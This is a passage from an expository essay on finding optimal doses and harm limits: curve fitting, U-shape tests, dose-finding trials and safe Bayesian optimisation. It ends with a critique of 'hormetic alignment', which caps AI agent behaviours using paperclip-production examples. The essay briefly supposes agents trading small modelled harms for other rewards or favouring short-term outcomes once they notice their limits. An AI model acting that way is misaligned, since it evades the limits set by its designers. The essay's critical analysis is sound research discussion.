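|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.1 | 0.071 | 3 | 0.82 |
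| 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0.025 | 0.0045 | 1 | 0.10 |

Doubling the range cuts the error to about an eighth of its original size. The office would need about 62 times as many measurements to get the same precision from orders of up to four clips.

In this example, one round of the larger orders loses 45 units of value compared with buying five clips every time, while one round of the smaller orders loses 55. The larger orders lose less because six clips are nearly as good as five. But before testing them, the office may not know whether eight clips are slightly wasteful or ruinous.

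The approximate formula can also understate how high the peak might be. For orders of up to four clips, it gives a 95% interval of 3.4 to 6.6. Fieller's method, which properly accounts for uncertainty in the denominator, gives 3.9 to 8.3 if the estimates equal the true values. The corresponding interval for the harm limit is 7.9 to 16.7. A cautious office would treat 7.9 as the limit, but that figure depends on the curve being quadratic, because none of these measurements comes from beyond the peak, where value falls.

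### A significant bend is not a peak

A curve that flattens without ever turning down can produce a statistically significant squared term in a quadratic fit and an estimated turning point within the data. Researchers often conclude from these two results that a relationship is U-shaped. Suppose clips are worth $10\ln(1+x)$, which never stops rising, and the office tests orders of 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16. The best-fitting quadratic peaks at 14.4 clips and is falling at 16. More data make this false decline look more certain, and with 100 measurements of each order, the fitted slope at 16 is about six standard errors below zero.

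*With or Without U?* (Lind and Mehlum, 2007) proposes a stricter test. For an inverted U, the slope must be significantly positive at the low end of the range and significantly negative at the high end. If each slope is tested one-sided at the 5% level, this is equivalent to checking that a 90% Fieller interval for the peak lies inside the range. Data from an office that tested only up to four clips would fail, because the slope there is still +2.

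The test matters most when the peak is close to the edge of the data. Lind and Mehlum apply it to 232 observations of income and inequality from 29 countries. Both coefficients of the quadratic are highly significant, with absolute $t$-values of 2.77 and 2.89. But the downward slope at the highest incomes has an absolute $t$-value of only 1.85, so the evidence for a fall is much weaker than the evidence for either coefficient. They also found seven articles in the *American Economic Review* since 2001 that used regression to identify a U shape, and none used this test.

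The test still assumes that the true curve is quadratic, so it doesn't solve the problem with the logarithm. Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, reports that the stricter version of the quadratic test can wrongly find a U shape in 100% of simulated samples from a logarithmic curve. Simonsohn instead fits one straight line to the low values and another to the high values, and concludes that there is a U shape if the slopes have opposite signs and are both significant.

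The lines don't have to meet, because each only estimates the average slope on its side. Choosing where to divide the data is the hard part. The procedure starts from the turning point of a flexible curve, then moves the division to give the weaker line more statistical power. In an office that has never ordered more than five clips, no division can help, because there is no data on the falling side.

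Yair Heller found a case where Simonsohn's test wrongly detected a U about 20% of the time because the noise was greater on the flat part of the curve. Simonsohn fixed this by using robust standard errors, which don't assume equal noise everywhere. In *Post-publication review succeeds again!* (2017), a post on his blog, Andrew Gelman welcomed the correction but doubted the value of the whole hypothesis-testing framework. A commenter, Dean Eckles, pointed out that Simonsohn supported the test with simulations and informal arguments, not a proof. Simulations can show that a method beats the quadratic in many cases, but they can't rule out another case like Heller's.

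Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, applied the two-lines test to a study of AI use and creativity at work. The study compared 188 workers' reports of how much they used AI with their supervisors' ratings of their creativity, and concluded that moderate use was best. The test found no significant reversal ($p = 0.81$). On a 7-point scale for AI use, 38% of the workers scored below 2 and fewer than 10% scored 6 or more. The quadratic rose steeply to fit the crowded low end, flattened in the middle and then had to turn down. When Simonsohn removed the workers who scored below 2, the inverted U disappeared, even though all the heavy users remained in the data.

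More flexible methods don't require choosing a formula, but they need other assumptions. *Non-Parametric Testing of U-Shaped Relationships* (Kostyshak, 2017) smooths the data just enough to leave a single turning point, then tests whether that much smoothing is plausible. *Testing nonparametric shape restrictions* (Komarova and Hidalgo, 2019) can test many shapes, but the researcher must know the turning point or estimate it first.

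Even when the only assumption is that the curve has a single peak, the fit can be poor if some measurements are much noisier than others. *Isotonic least squares is robust to heteroscedasticity, unimodal least squares is not* (2026) proves that least squares tolerates this uneven noise when the curve can only rise, but not when it can rise and then fall. A curve that can only rise can't follow one measurement that is far too high in the middle of the range, because it would have to stay high afterwards. A single-peaked curve can put its peak there and fall immediately afterwards.

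Uncertainty about a turning point can be large in real data too. *Uric acid-to-high-density lipoprotein cholesterol ratio and incident vascular calcification*, a study of people with type 2 diabetes, estimated that the relationship between this ratio and hardening of the arteries changed at 11.4. Repeatedly resampling the data gave a 95% interval of 9.2 to 20.8 for that turning point. The interval for the change in slope included zero, so there may have been no turning point.

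### From tested doses to a benchmark

Toxicologists face the same choice between comparing groups, which gives the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), and fitting a curve, which gives the benchmark dose.

Suppose a toxicologist gives three groups of 50 animals daily doses of 0, 50 and 100. None of the control animals becomes ill, compared with 4 at the middle dose and 10 at the high dose. The difference between 0 and 4 isn't statistically significant ($p = 0.12$), so the NOAEL is 50, although 8% of the animals at that dose become ill.

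To estimate a benchmark dose, the toxicologist might fit two risk curves, $1 - e^{-bx}$ and $1 - e^{-cx^2}$. The first predicts 4.8 and 9.2 sick animals in the two treated groups, and the second predicts 3.0 and 10.9. The data aren't enough to distinguish the curves, but the curves give different benchmark doses.

| Curve | Dose with 10% extra risk | Lower 95% bound | Dose with 0.1% extra risk |
|---|---|---|---|
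| $1 - e^{-bx}$ | 52 | 34 | 0.5 |
| $1 - e^{-cx^2}$ | 65 | 53 | 6.4 |

Model averaging combines the two curves, with weights that depend on how well each fits, so the lower bound accounts for uncertainty about which curve is right. The European Food Safety Authority's 2022 guidance recommends this approach. Here the weights are nearly equal, and 5% of the combined distribution lies below a dose of about 37. That dose becomes the lower bound, and it is well below the NOAEL of 50.

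Averaging accounts only for the curves the toxicologist listed. It also can't compensate for extrapolating to risks far below those in the data. The two curves differ by about a quarter at 10% extra risk, but by a factor of nearly 13 at 0.1%.

Clinical researchers have also found that fitting a model uses data more efficiently than comparing doses separately. *A Bayesian quasi-likelihood design for identifying the minimum effective dose* tested a model-based method against analysis of variance, which compares the dose groups without assuming a curve. In simulated trials, the model-based method's power to detect that a drug worked was 13 percentage points higher on average, and up to 24.6 points higher.

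### Raising the dose a few patients at a time

Early trials of cancer drugs are used to find the maximum tolerated dose, the highest dose at which the rate of serious side effects stays near an acceptable level, often between 20% and 33%. Patients enter in small groups, and each group's results determine the next group's dose.

The traditional method is the 3+3 rule:

1. Give three patients the lowest dose.
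2. If none has a serious side effect, give the next three a higher dose.
3. If one does, give three more patients the same dose. Go higher only if none of these three has a serious side effect.
4. If at least two patients at a dose have serious side effects, stop and select the dose below it.

The rule assumes that a higher dose is never safer, but it needs no formula for how the risk rises. If the true rate of serious side effects at a dose is $p$, the trial goes higher with probability

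$$(1-p)^3 + 3p(1-p)^2(1-p)^3$$

This probability is 91% if $p$ is 0.1, 49% if $p$ is 0.3 and 17% if $p$ is 0.5. So when a dose has exactly the target rate of 30%, the rule rejects it as too toxic about half the time. The rule also makes each decision without using the results from lower doses.

The continual reassessment method (CRM) uses all the results so far. Before the trial, the researchers choose a set of possible dose-toxicity curves and a prior probability for each. After each group, they update the probabilities and select the dose whose estimated toxicity is closest to the target.

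Suppose there are four doses, the target is 30%, and the researchers consider three equally likely curves. They give dose 2 to three patients, and two have serious side effects.

| Curve | Toxicity at doses 1 to 4 | Prior probability | Chance of this result | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 3%, 7%, 15%, 30% | 33% | 1.4% | 5% |
| Middle | 7%, 15%, 30%, 50% | 33% | 5.7% | 22% |
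| Severe | 15%, 30%, 50%, 70% | 33% | 18.9% | 73% |

Each curve's updated probability is its prior probability multiplied by the chance of the result under that curve, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The estimated toxicity at each dose is then the average over the curves, weighted by these probabilities. It rises from 17% to 25% at dose 2 and from 32% to 44% at dose 3. The CRM would have favoured dose 3 before the result and now favours dose 2. The 3+3 rule would stop and choose dose 1.

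Real versions usually apply the same principle to a continuous family of curves instead of three. The prior compensates for the small number of patients in the trial, and after only three patients it still strongly influences the next dose.

### How often do these designs find the right dose?

*Changing the Paradigm for the Treatment and Development of New Therapies*, a paper about the kidney disease FSGS, compares the two methods in 10,000 simulated trials per scenario. The CRM needed about 12 patients on average. In the paper's table, a dose counts as right if its true rate of serious side effects is 30%, and as too toxic if the rate is higher.

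| True toxicity at doses 1 to 4 | Right dose, 3+3 | Right dose, CRM | Too toxic, 3+3 | Too toxic, CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 30%, 40%, 60% | 35% | 62% | 15% | 27% |
| 5%, 5%, 30%, 30% | 46% | 72% | None available | None available |
| 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% | 31% | 42% | None available | None available |
| 0%, 25%, 30%, 45% | 25% | 34% | 5% | 12% |

The CRM chose the right dose more often than the 3+3 rule in every scenario, but it also chose excessively toxic doses more often where they existed. It treats overshooting and undershooting the target by the same amount as equally bad. In the first scenario, the 3+3 rule selected dose 1 half the time, even though that dose caused no serious side effects. This is a serious mistake if the drug needs a higher dose to work, but it doesn't directly injure anyone.

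The advantage can disappear in very small trials. Hinsley, in *Selected Abstracts from the 2019 NCRI Cancer Conference*, simulated trials with three doses and at most 18 patients. The 3+3 rule found the right dose 46% of the time on average across six scenarios. The CRM's average ranged from 36% to 49%, depending on the prior and the size of each group. With one prior, its success rate varied between 10% and 81% across the scenarios, because the method did well only when the prior was close to the truth.

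The shape of the curve matters at least as much as the design. In *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics of various Phase I oncology*, the true toxicity rates at three neighbouring doses were 4%, 20% and 71%, with a target of 20%. Several designs found the right dose between 76% and 80% of the time because the rates at the neighbouring doses were so far from the target. The median number of patients ranged from 6 to 25 across all the designs compared.

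Enrolling more patients doesn't guarantee a precise answer when neighbouring doses are similar. *BE-BOIN* simulates a design for drugs whose side effects may appear late. After the first stage, the design identified the maximum tolerated dose in 55% of simulated trials on average, although many of the trials enrolled more than 70 patients in total. A version based on the continual reassessment method (CRM) identified it in 52% and gave 3.9 more patients an excessive dose.

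### When the benefit peaks before the side effects do

The maximum tolerated dose is the best dose only if a higher dose always works better. This is a common assumption for chemotherapy. According to *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions*, many newer drugs that act through the immune system stop becoming more effective above some dose, while their toxicity continues to rise. For these drugs, researchers look for the optimal biological dose, which gives the best balance of benefit and harm.

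Suppose the true rates at four doses are as follows. The last two columns show the response rate minus the rate of serious side effects, first with the two weighted equally and then with each side effect counting as 0.4 of a response.

| Dose | Patients who respond | Serious side effects | Equal weight | Weight of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 15 | 18 |
| 2 | 45% | 10% | **35** | 41 |
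| 3 | 50% | 20% | 30 | **42** |
| 4 | 40% | 30% | 10 | 28 |

With a toxicity target of 30%, the maximum tolerated dose is dose 4, although more patients respond at dose 3. Dose 2 is better than either if a side effect is as bad as a response is good. Toxicity data alone cannot show which dose is best, because that also depends on the response rates and on how people weigh the two outcomes. *Bayesian Approaches in Drug Development*, which reviews 2026 draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, likewise says that the ordinary CRM cannot identify the optimal biological dose.

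EffTox, one of the designs in that review, estimates efficacy and toxicity together. Doctors specify which combinations of the two they consider equally desirable, and the design selects the most desirable dose that passes limits for safety and efficacy. BOIN12 uses a utility score and a decision table prepared in advance, which makes it easier to follow during a trial.

Some designs allow efficacy to follow an inverted U as the dose increases. *Extensions of the mTPI and TEQR designs to include non-monotone efficacy* (Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues, 2018) uses isotonic regression after the trial, which averages neighbouring results that are in the wrong order. For example, if equally large groups at increasing doses have toxicity rates of 10%, 30% and 20%, the method changes the last two to 25%, because it assumes that toxicity can't fall as the dose increases. For efficacy, it can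 allow a rise followed by a fall.

A design called TITE-B starts instead with a list of possible efficacy curves. The version tested in *Joint TITE-CRM* uses eleven curves, six of which each peak at a different dose and five of which reach a plateau. The design can find a peak at any of the six doses, but the trial has to distinguish between all eleven curves. Despite its flexibility about the location of the peak, TITE-B made fewer correct recommendations than two other model-based designs that also allowed for delayed outcomes, in 20 scenarios with 1,000 simulated trials each.

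The best way to allocate patients also depends on which dose the researchers want to estimate. *Nature-inspired metaheuristics for optimizing dose-finding and computationally challenging clinical trial designs* simulated four ways of allocating 40 patients. The allocation with the smallest error for the maximum tolerated dose had a slightly larger error for the optimal biological dose than the best allocation for that dose (0.57 compared with 0.53).

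### Testing only what looks safe

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm designed to find a maximum without testing any option whose value is below a safety threshold. It needs at least one option already known to be safe. It models the unknown curve with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves that gives each option an estimate and upper and lower confidence bounds.

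SafeOpt also assumes a Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how much value can change per unit. If $\ell(x)$ is the lower bound at a tested or otherwise safe option $x$, another option $x'$ counts as safe when

$$\ell(x) - L\,|x' - x| \ge h$$

where $h$ is the safety threshold. Among the safe options, SafeOpt considers those that might be the best and those that might help to prove further options safe. It tests the one with the widest gap between its bounds.

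Suppose the office knows that two clips are safe, wants no order to have a negative value, and correctly assumes that the value changes by at most 10 per clip between zero and ten clips. If it could measure each value exactly, the safe range would grow like this:

1. Two clips are worth 16, so three must be worth at least 6. Four might be worth −4, so they aren't safe yet.
2. Three clips turn out to be worth 21, so orders of up to five are safe.
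3. Five clips are worth 25, so orders of up to seven are safe.
4. Seven clips are worth 21, so orders of up to nine are safe.
5. Nine clips are worth only 9. Ten might be worth −1, so the range stops growing.

The office finds the peak at five without crossing the harm limit. If the measurements were noisy, it would have to use the lower bounds instead of the exact values and would advance more slowly. SafeOpt may also keep testing towards the edge after passing the first peak, since there could be a higher one further out.

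The result depends heavily on $L$. If the office's catalogue goes up to twenty clips, where the curve is much steeper, a valid $L$ is 30. Three clips might then be worth −14, so the office could never move beyond two. If the office instead assumes $L$ is 4, it will move from two clips to six and then consider twelve safe, although twelve are worth −24.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability set in advance, SafeOpt tests only safe options and eventually comes close to the best one it can safely reach. SafeOpt cannot reach a better option on the other side of an unsafe range. The proof also needs an upper limit on the curve's norm in the space that the Gaussian process defines. This norm grows as the curve becomes larger or less smooth, and few people could estimate it for a real system.

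In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found that, as far as they knew, every implementation had replaced the required confidence bounds with rules of thumb, which removed the guarantee. They propose one version that uses valid bounds and another, LoSBO, whose safety depends on the Lipschitz constant but not on the norm. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that setting the limit on the norm too low led to significant safety violations in experiments.

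Other versions rely on different assumptions, though all of them must assume something about the untested options. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), which tuned the controls of small drones, judged safety directly from the confidence bounds. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm from data and proves a safety guarantee for the result. *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) deals with cases such as drug doses, where the danger comes from going too high, and assumes that a quantity keeps rising.

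### Disasters that haven't happened yet

If the chance of a disaster is $p$ per trial, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce such a lucky run at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. After 10 trials without a disaster, it gives an upper bound of 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. The exact bound falls to 3.0% after 100 trials and 0.3% after 1,000. The EPA's limit of 31% for ten animals is higher because it comes from a two-sided interval, which leaves only 2.5% above the upper limit.

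Suppose an office has placed 30 orders of five clips without breaking its printer, and a broken printer would mean a loss of 325 units. The risk of a break could still be nearly 10% per order. The expected loss would then be about 31 units, more than the 25 units the clips are worth. The office would need about 975 orders without a broken printer to bring the largest plausible expected loss below 1 unit per order.

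The rule applies only to trials like those already completed. If the printer always breaks on the sixteenth clip, we could fill a million orders of fifteen without finding out. If harm can only increase with the number of clips, the upper limit on risk at fifteen also applies at ten, but the safe record at fifteen gives no upper limit on the risk at sixteen.

In the threshold version of the office example, value levels off at 25 at five clips and drops to −300 at sixteen. Suppose the office has tested up to fifteen clips and seen no drop in value.

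| Method | Assumption in place of data | Conclusion about sixteen clips |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic fitted to orders of 0, 5, 10 and 15 | The curve is a smooth parabola | Worth about 21 |
| 3+3 rule | Harm rises with the amount | Worth trying next |
| CRM | One of the curves in the prior is right | Low risk, unless the prior includes a cliff |
| SafeOpt with $L = 10$ | Value changes by at most 10 per clip | Worth at least 15, so safe to try |
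| SafeOpt with $L = 325$ | Value changes by at most 325 per clip | Not safe to try |

A smooth curve fitted only to observations below the cliff can't reveal the cliff. Only the value of $L$ in the last row keeps the office below it, but with that value the office could never have explored beyond its first safe order. Because better measurements at fifteen clips wouldn't help, the office needs another kind of information, such as the printer's specifications or a test on a spare machine.

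### How far below the peak to aim

The best amount to choose may differ from even a good estimate of the peak. The office should aim for the middle of its estimate if too little and too much are equally bad, and lower if too much is worse.

Suppose each clip below the true peak costs $c_u$ and each clip above it costs $c_o$. Ordering slightly more helps if the peak is still higher and hurts if the office has already passed it. The two effects balance at the amount $x$ where

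$$P(\text{peak} < x) = \frac{c_u}{c_u + c_o}$$

If an extra clip is nine times as bad as a missing one, the office should accept only a 10% chance of overshooting. The table uses the two standard errors from the quadratic example, assuming the uncertainty about the peak is normally distributed around five clips.

| Cost of excess relative to shortage | Order after testing up to 4 clips | Order after testing up to 8 clips |
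|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 9 times | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| 99 times | 3.1 | 4.8 |

With better data, the office can order closer to the peak. But caution can prevent it from getting that data, since an office that always orders three clips will never learn what happens at six.

Uncertainty about the printer's limit is a reason to order fewer clips, even if the office knows exactly where the peak is. Suppose the office believes that the limit follows a normal distribution with a mean of 10 clips and a standard deviation of 2, and that exceeding it subtracts 325 from the order's value. The chance of breaking the printer is about 0.6% with five clips and 0.13% with four. After subtracting the expected damage, five clips are worth 23.0 and four are worth 23.6, so four is the better order.

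This calculation depends on the extreme end of the distribution, where the office has the least evidence. If the chance of breaking the printer were instead 3% with five clips, 2% with four and 1% with three, the orders would be worth 15.25, 17.5 and 17.75. The office should then order three clips, although its best estimate of the peak hasn't changed.

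## Hormetic alignment: dose-response limits for AI behaviour

Hormetic alignment applies dose-response modelling to AI behaviour. Henry and colleagues treat each repeatable action, such as making a paperclip, as a dose of a drug that is good in moderation and harmful when repeated too often. An AI system would estimate the best amount and a safe limit for each behaviour before acting. The researchers first described the idea in a 2024 preprint as HALO (Hormetic ALignment via Opponent processes) and published it in *SN Computer Science* in October 2025.

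Limits of this kind could catch the cumulative harm that people miss when they judge one action at a time.

### Opponent processes

The underlying theory, which the psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed in 1974, is that a pleasant experience sets off two responses. The first, the a-process, is short and pleasant. The second, the b-process, is unpleasant, weaker and longer, and may involve craving or low mood. Someone who eats a sweet feels a brief lift and then a slight dip. If they eat another before the dip has passed, they start from a lower point. As the dips accumulate, the person's normal mood falls, a change called allostasis.

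In *Behavioral Posology*, named after the study of drug doses, Henry, Pedersen and colleagues (2023) turned this theory into a model of habits such as gaming and social media use. They define the dose of one session as its potency multiplied by its length. By varying only how often sessions occur, they can estimate the frequency at which a habit starts to do more harm than good.

### Six equations

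The paperclip model tracks each clip's effects through six compartments, much as pharmacologists track a drug through the body. Each equation gives the rate at which one compartment fills and drains.

1. **Dose.** Each clip adds one unit, which drains away within minutes.
2. **Pleasant signal.** This fills with whatever drains from the dose, and has a half-life of about 35 minutes.
3. **Unpleasant signal.** This fills with whatever drains from the pleasant signal, and has a half-life of almost three hours.
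4. **Pleasant effect.** A Hill curve converts the pleasant signal into a feeling, with a maximum strength of 1.
5. **Unpleasant effect.** A second Hill curve does the same for the unpleasant signal. Its maximum is 3, but it needs a much stronger signal.
6. **Net pleasure.** This is driven by the pleasant effect minus the unpleasant one, and fades quickly.

If clips arrive at a constant rate of $f$ per minute, the compartments settle at steady levels. The pleasant signal settles at $f/0.02 = 50f$ and the unpleasant signal at $f/0.004 = 250f$. With the default settings, net pleasure is then

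$$H(f) = \frac{(50f)^2}{1 + (50f)^2} - \frac{3\,(250f)^2}{C^2 + (250f)^2}$$

Here $C$ is the strength at which the unpleasant signal produces half its maximum effect. Henry and colleagues call it $EC_{50b}$, and it is the only parameter they adjust for the paperclip examples. If $C$ is below about 8.66, no rate of production is beneficial.

### Clips per minute

In the first example, ten office workers need a steady supply of 0.015 clips a minute, or roughly one an hour. Henry and colleagues chose $C$ to put the peak at that rate. They report a harm limit of 0.025 clips a minute and give $C$ as 9.2.

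These numbers are inconsistent. With $C = 9.2$, the formula peaks at 0.006 clips a minute and returns to zero at 0.009, so the supposedly best rate of 0.015 would do harm. With $C = 12.4$, the value given for the second example, the formula peaks at 0.0150 and returns to zero at 0.0251. Both versions of the paper contain this mismatch. A different dose scale doesn't explain it, because the preprint's code uses a dose of one unit per clip. Henry and colleagues seem to have swapped the two values of $C$.

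The table uses $C = 12.4$.

| Clips per minute | Pleasant effect | Unpleasant effect | Net pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.015 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 0.025 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 2.41 | −1.45 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.99 | −1.99 |
| 1 million | 1.00 | 3.00 | −2.00 |

The formula treats the clips as a continuous stream. Treating them as separate events lowers the peak only slightly, to about 0.0135 a minute.

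### A batch of clips

In the second example, the office is sometimes busier and needs a batch of five clips. The total value of a batch is its net pleasure added up over time, including the long dip after the last clip. Henry and colleagues report a peak at five clips and a limit of about twelve, with $C = 12.4$.

The preprint's code makes one clip every 50 minutes by default. At that spacing, the printed value of 12.4 gives no limit at all, because each extra clip always adds at least 3 units to the total. An agent that used it would go on making clips forever. With $C = 9.2$, the totals match the reported results:

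| Clips in the batch | Total value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14 |
| 4 | 38 |
| 5 | 39 |
| 6 | 37 |
| 12 | 0 |

Swapping the two values therefore reproduces all four reported results. The mistake is easy to correct, but getting this one parameter wrong makes the recommended rate harmful in one case and removes the limit in the other.

The period over which the agent adds up the effects also matters, because the pleasant effects come first. The preprint's code runs for 4,000 minutes, which is long enough to include the later, unpleasant ones. If the agent stopped counting ten hours after the first clip, a batch of twelve would appear to be worth 87 and a batch of five only 42. Henry and colleagues warn that a short simulation overstates the benefits. They also suggest that an agent might start favouring short-term outcomes once it notices its limits, so designers should build in a priority for long-term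 welfare.

The model's main advantage over a fixed target is that it accounts for timing. If the agent makes one clip a day, the unpleasant signal has almost worn off before the next clip, and five clips are worth 68 instead of 39. This makes sense for meals or phone notifications, whose effects wear off.

Letting the unpleasant signal fade makes less sense for paperclips, which remain until someone uses them. At 0.015 clips a minute, an agent working around the clock makes about 22 a day, or nearly 8,000 a year. If the workers stopped using clips, the agent would still treat 22 new ones a day as ideal. To represent lasting harm, the designer would have to make the signal fade much more slowly or not at all.

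### Far beyond the limit

Henry and colleagues introduce their model with a curve on which each extra paperclip is worth less than the one before, so total value can fall without limit. In their six equations, however, the pleasant effect can't exceed 1 and the unpleasant effect can't exceed 3, so steady net pleasure never falls below −2. As a result, the equations rate making one paperclip a minute as almost as bad as making a million a minute.

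The total value of a batch can fall further, because a larger batch keeps the unpleasant effect near its maximum for longer, but this time grows only with the logarithm of the number of clips. With $C = 9.2$, a million clips made at once have a total value of about −8,200, and a trillion have a total value of about −17,800, which is little more than twice the harm for a million times as many clips. Henry and colleagues write that their method considers "the ethical implications of mass extinction due to overproduction", but these numbers don't reflect the loss of everyone on earth.

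This matters if the agent can trade net pleasure against another reward. Going from the best rate to a million clips a minute lowers net pleasure by only 2.11 units, so a bonus of 3 would outweigh the loss. An agent stays below the harm limit if it only maximises net pleasure, or if the designer enforces the limit as a strict rule.

A designer could raise the maximum unpleasant effect, but could not use the peak to decide how high to set it, because all three settings below peak at 0.015 clips a minute.

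| Maximum unpleasant effect | $C$ | Harm limit | Lowest possible net pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.8 | 0.027 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 0.025 | −2 |
| 10 | 24.1 | 0.024 | −9 |

The harm limits are nearly the same, so a designer who knew both the peak and the limit would still have little idea how bad the worst outcome could be. If the catastrophe threshold were −5, only the last setting could cross it.

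Some settings have no harm limit. If the maximum unpleasant effect is smaller than the maximum pleasant effect, sufficiently high rates of behaviour are always beneficial. In some of the preprint's simulations, total utility falls below zero but becomes positive again at extremely high rates. Henry and colleagues say designers should exclude such settings because they could produce a paperclip maximiser.

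### From paperclips to other behaviours

Paperclip production is meant to be one of many "seed behaviours", for which people choose the parameters by hand. The agent then uses these examples to estimate limits for new behaviours:

1. The developer stores the parameters of the seed behaviours in a database.
2. The agent examines its surroundings and proposes several actions.
3. For each action, it searches the database for similar behaviours. If it finds any, it estimates the new parameters from theirs. Otherwise, it asks a person.
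4. It calculates the peak and the harm limit, and adds the new parameters to the database.
5. It chooses the action with the best combination of peak and limit, carries it out for a set time, and starts again.

The database is easier to inspect than a neural network's reward model, because a developer can plot the curve for any behaviour and see why the agent stops where it does. Henry and colleagues hope a weaker AI model could help people build the database, and a stronger model could then generalise from it.

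However, the "best combination" in the last step is undefined. If one action has a higher peak but a lower limit than another, the algorithm doesn't determine which to choose. Errors can also spread, because the agent uses its estimates as examples for later ones. If each estimated limit were 10% higher than the one it was based on, the tenth in the chain would be 2.6 times too high.

Even a single moderate error can be serious. In the rate example, if the true value of $C$ were 10.1 instead of 12.4, making 0.015 clips a minute would do more harm than good.

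Henry and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail on behaviours unlike any in the database. They propose that the agent should then raise an error and ask for help, but say it is hard to decide when a behaviour is unfamiliar enough to require this. They also note that the agent may confuse nearly identical actions that differ only in context, such as sending a reminder to a colleague and sending one to ten thousand strangers. They suggest setting the harm limit lower at first and raising it as trust in the reward model grows. Dose-finding trials offer more precise rules for doing this.

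### What comes from data

Henry and colleagues chose the peaks they wanted in the paperclip examples, then adjusted $C$ until the model produced them. *Behavioral Posology* states that they chose the other parameters arbitrarily, to imitate how the brain releases and clears dopamine. None of these numbers come from observations of people. Henry and colleagues didn't train an agent to use the limits.

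The examples therefore show that the equations can reproduce a peak the designer already knows, but not that the method can discover an unknown one. The reported harm limits are new results, but they follow from the chosen settings.

The closest human evidence comes from a small diary study in Henry's doctoral thesis, *The Opponent Process Model of Problematic Pornography Use* (2024), in which 22 people repeatedly reported their feelings on their phones. The results suggested that pornography use with masturbation had negative after-effects, probably lasting at least a few hours. These effects were worse for people who morally disapproved of their own behaviour. Henry cautions that many of the findings need replication.

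This gives some support to the idea of a b-process, but not to the curve that hormetic alignment needs. Participants' frequency of pornography use varied during the study, which made its effect hard to measure. Henry left that question for later research. To find a harm limit for an AI system's behaviour, researchers would also need to measure how people respond to what the system does, not only to their own habits. Henry and colleagues propose collecting this kind of data with more diary studies and brain scans.

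### A regulator for film recommendations

The same team did test a related idea in software. In *Reducing echo chamber effects*, Henry, Pedersen and colleagues (2025) built a regulator that limits how often a recommendation system suggests one type of content. They chose horror films, assuming that viewers enjoy them occasionally but become anxious if they watch too many.

In the simulations, each viewer in a group of 50 watched 50 films, one every three days. The program picked each film at random from the top 20 recommendations. Every horror film added to the viewer's load, which decayed with a half-life of 100 hours in the basic version. The higher the load, the further down the list the program moved other horror films.

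The regulator reduced the share of horror films without removing them permanently. After a long break, the load became small enough for the films to return. Doubling the strength of each dose had about the same effect as doubling its half-life. For a viewer who watched only horror films, for example, the load would settle at about 0.20 in the basic version, 0.41 with the stronger dose and 0.36 with the longer half-life.

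This shows that a developer can add such a regulator to an existing system without retraining it. But the main simulations left out the pleasant a-process, so the regulator had no peak to locate, and each horror film only made the next one less likely. The study also measured what simulated viewers watched, not how real people felt, so it can't show that the chosen limits were healthy.

Henry and colleagues call for trials with real users and for tests that regulate several genres at once. They also note that a company could lose advertising revenue by showing less of its most engaging content. Users might also reject the regulator if it seemed like censorship, so the team suggests giving them simple dials to control it.

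### Pleasure as the measure of value

Hormetic alignment judges an action by how people feel afterwards. Henry and colleagues accept that pleasure is only part of what matters and hope to add social, economic, legal and ethical considerations. If some feelings can't be measured on the same scale, the agent could use a separate curve for each and stay within the lowest limit.

This would make the agent more cautious, but harm that nobody feels would not appear in any of the curves. If the paperclip factory slowly polluted a river, the office workers might still be happy with their clips for years. The agent could also raise measured pleasure in ways people would object to. Henry and colleagues give the example of stimulating the brain's reward centres with electrodes. They also warn that someone could deliberately reverse the reward, as researchers did with a drug-discovery model that then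 designed lethal toxins. They reply that developers must secure the reward model and study what causes human emotions, which are sensible aims but don't yet amount to a defence.

The paper's name for the harm limit, the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), could also cause trouble. The limit comes from a formula, not from tested doses. In the rate example, the unpleasant effect at the limit is 0.61, more than twice its level at the peak. A developer who took the name literally might consider 0.025 clips a minute harmless, although the harm at that rate cancels out the entire benefit.

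### Several agents, each within its limit

The limits apply to one agent repeating one behaviour, but people experience the combined effect of everything around them. Suppose two agents serve the same office and each makes clips at the best rate of 0.015 a minute. Together they make 0.03 a minute, which is above the harm limit. Net pleasure falls from 0.11 with one agent to −0.11 with two and −1.72 with ten, even though no agent exceeds its own limit.

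Henry and colleagues suggest that several agents could pool what they learn in a shared database. That would help the agents agree on the limit, but they would also need a shared record of how many clips the office had received to know how much of the limit the others had already used.

Different behaviours can add up in the same way. An agent could make clips, staples and folders, each within its own limit, and still fill every cupboard. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that behaviours interact and propose analysing them together, but say this requires a better understanding of individual and group psychology.

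The designer must also decide what counts as one dose. In the paperclip examples, each action makes one clip and has a potency of 1. If the agent starts making boxes of 100 clips and the designer doesn't change the potency, a batch of five boxes will look ideal, although it contains 500 clips.
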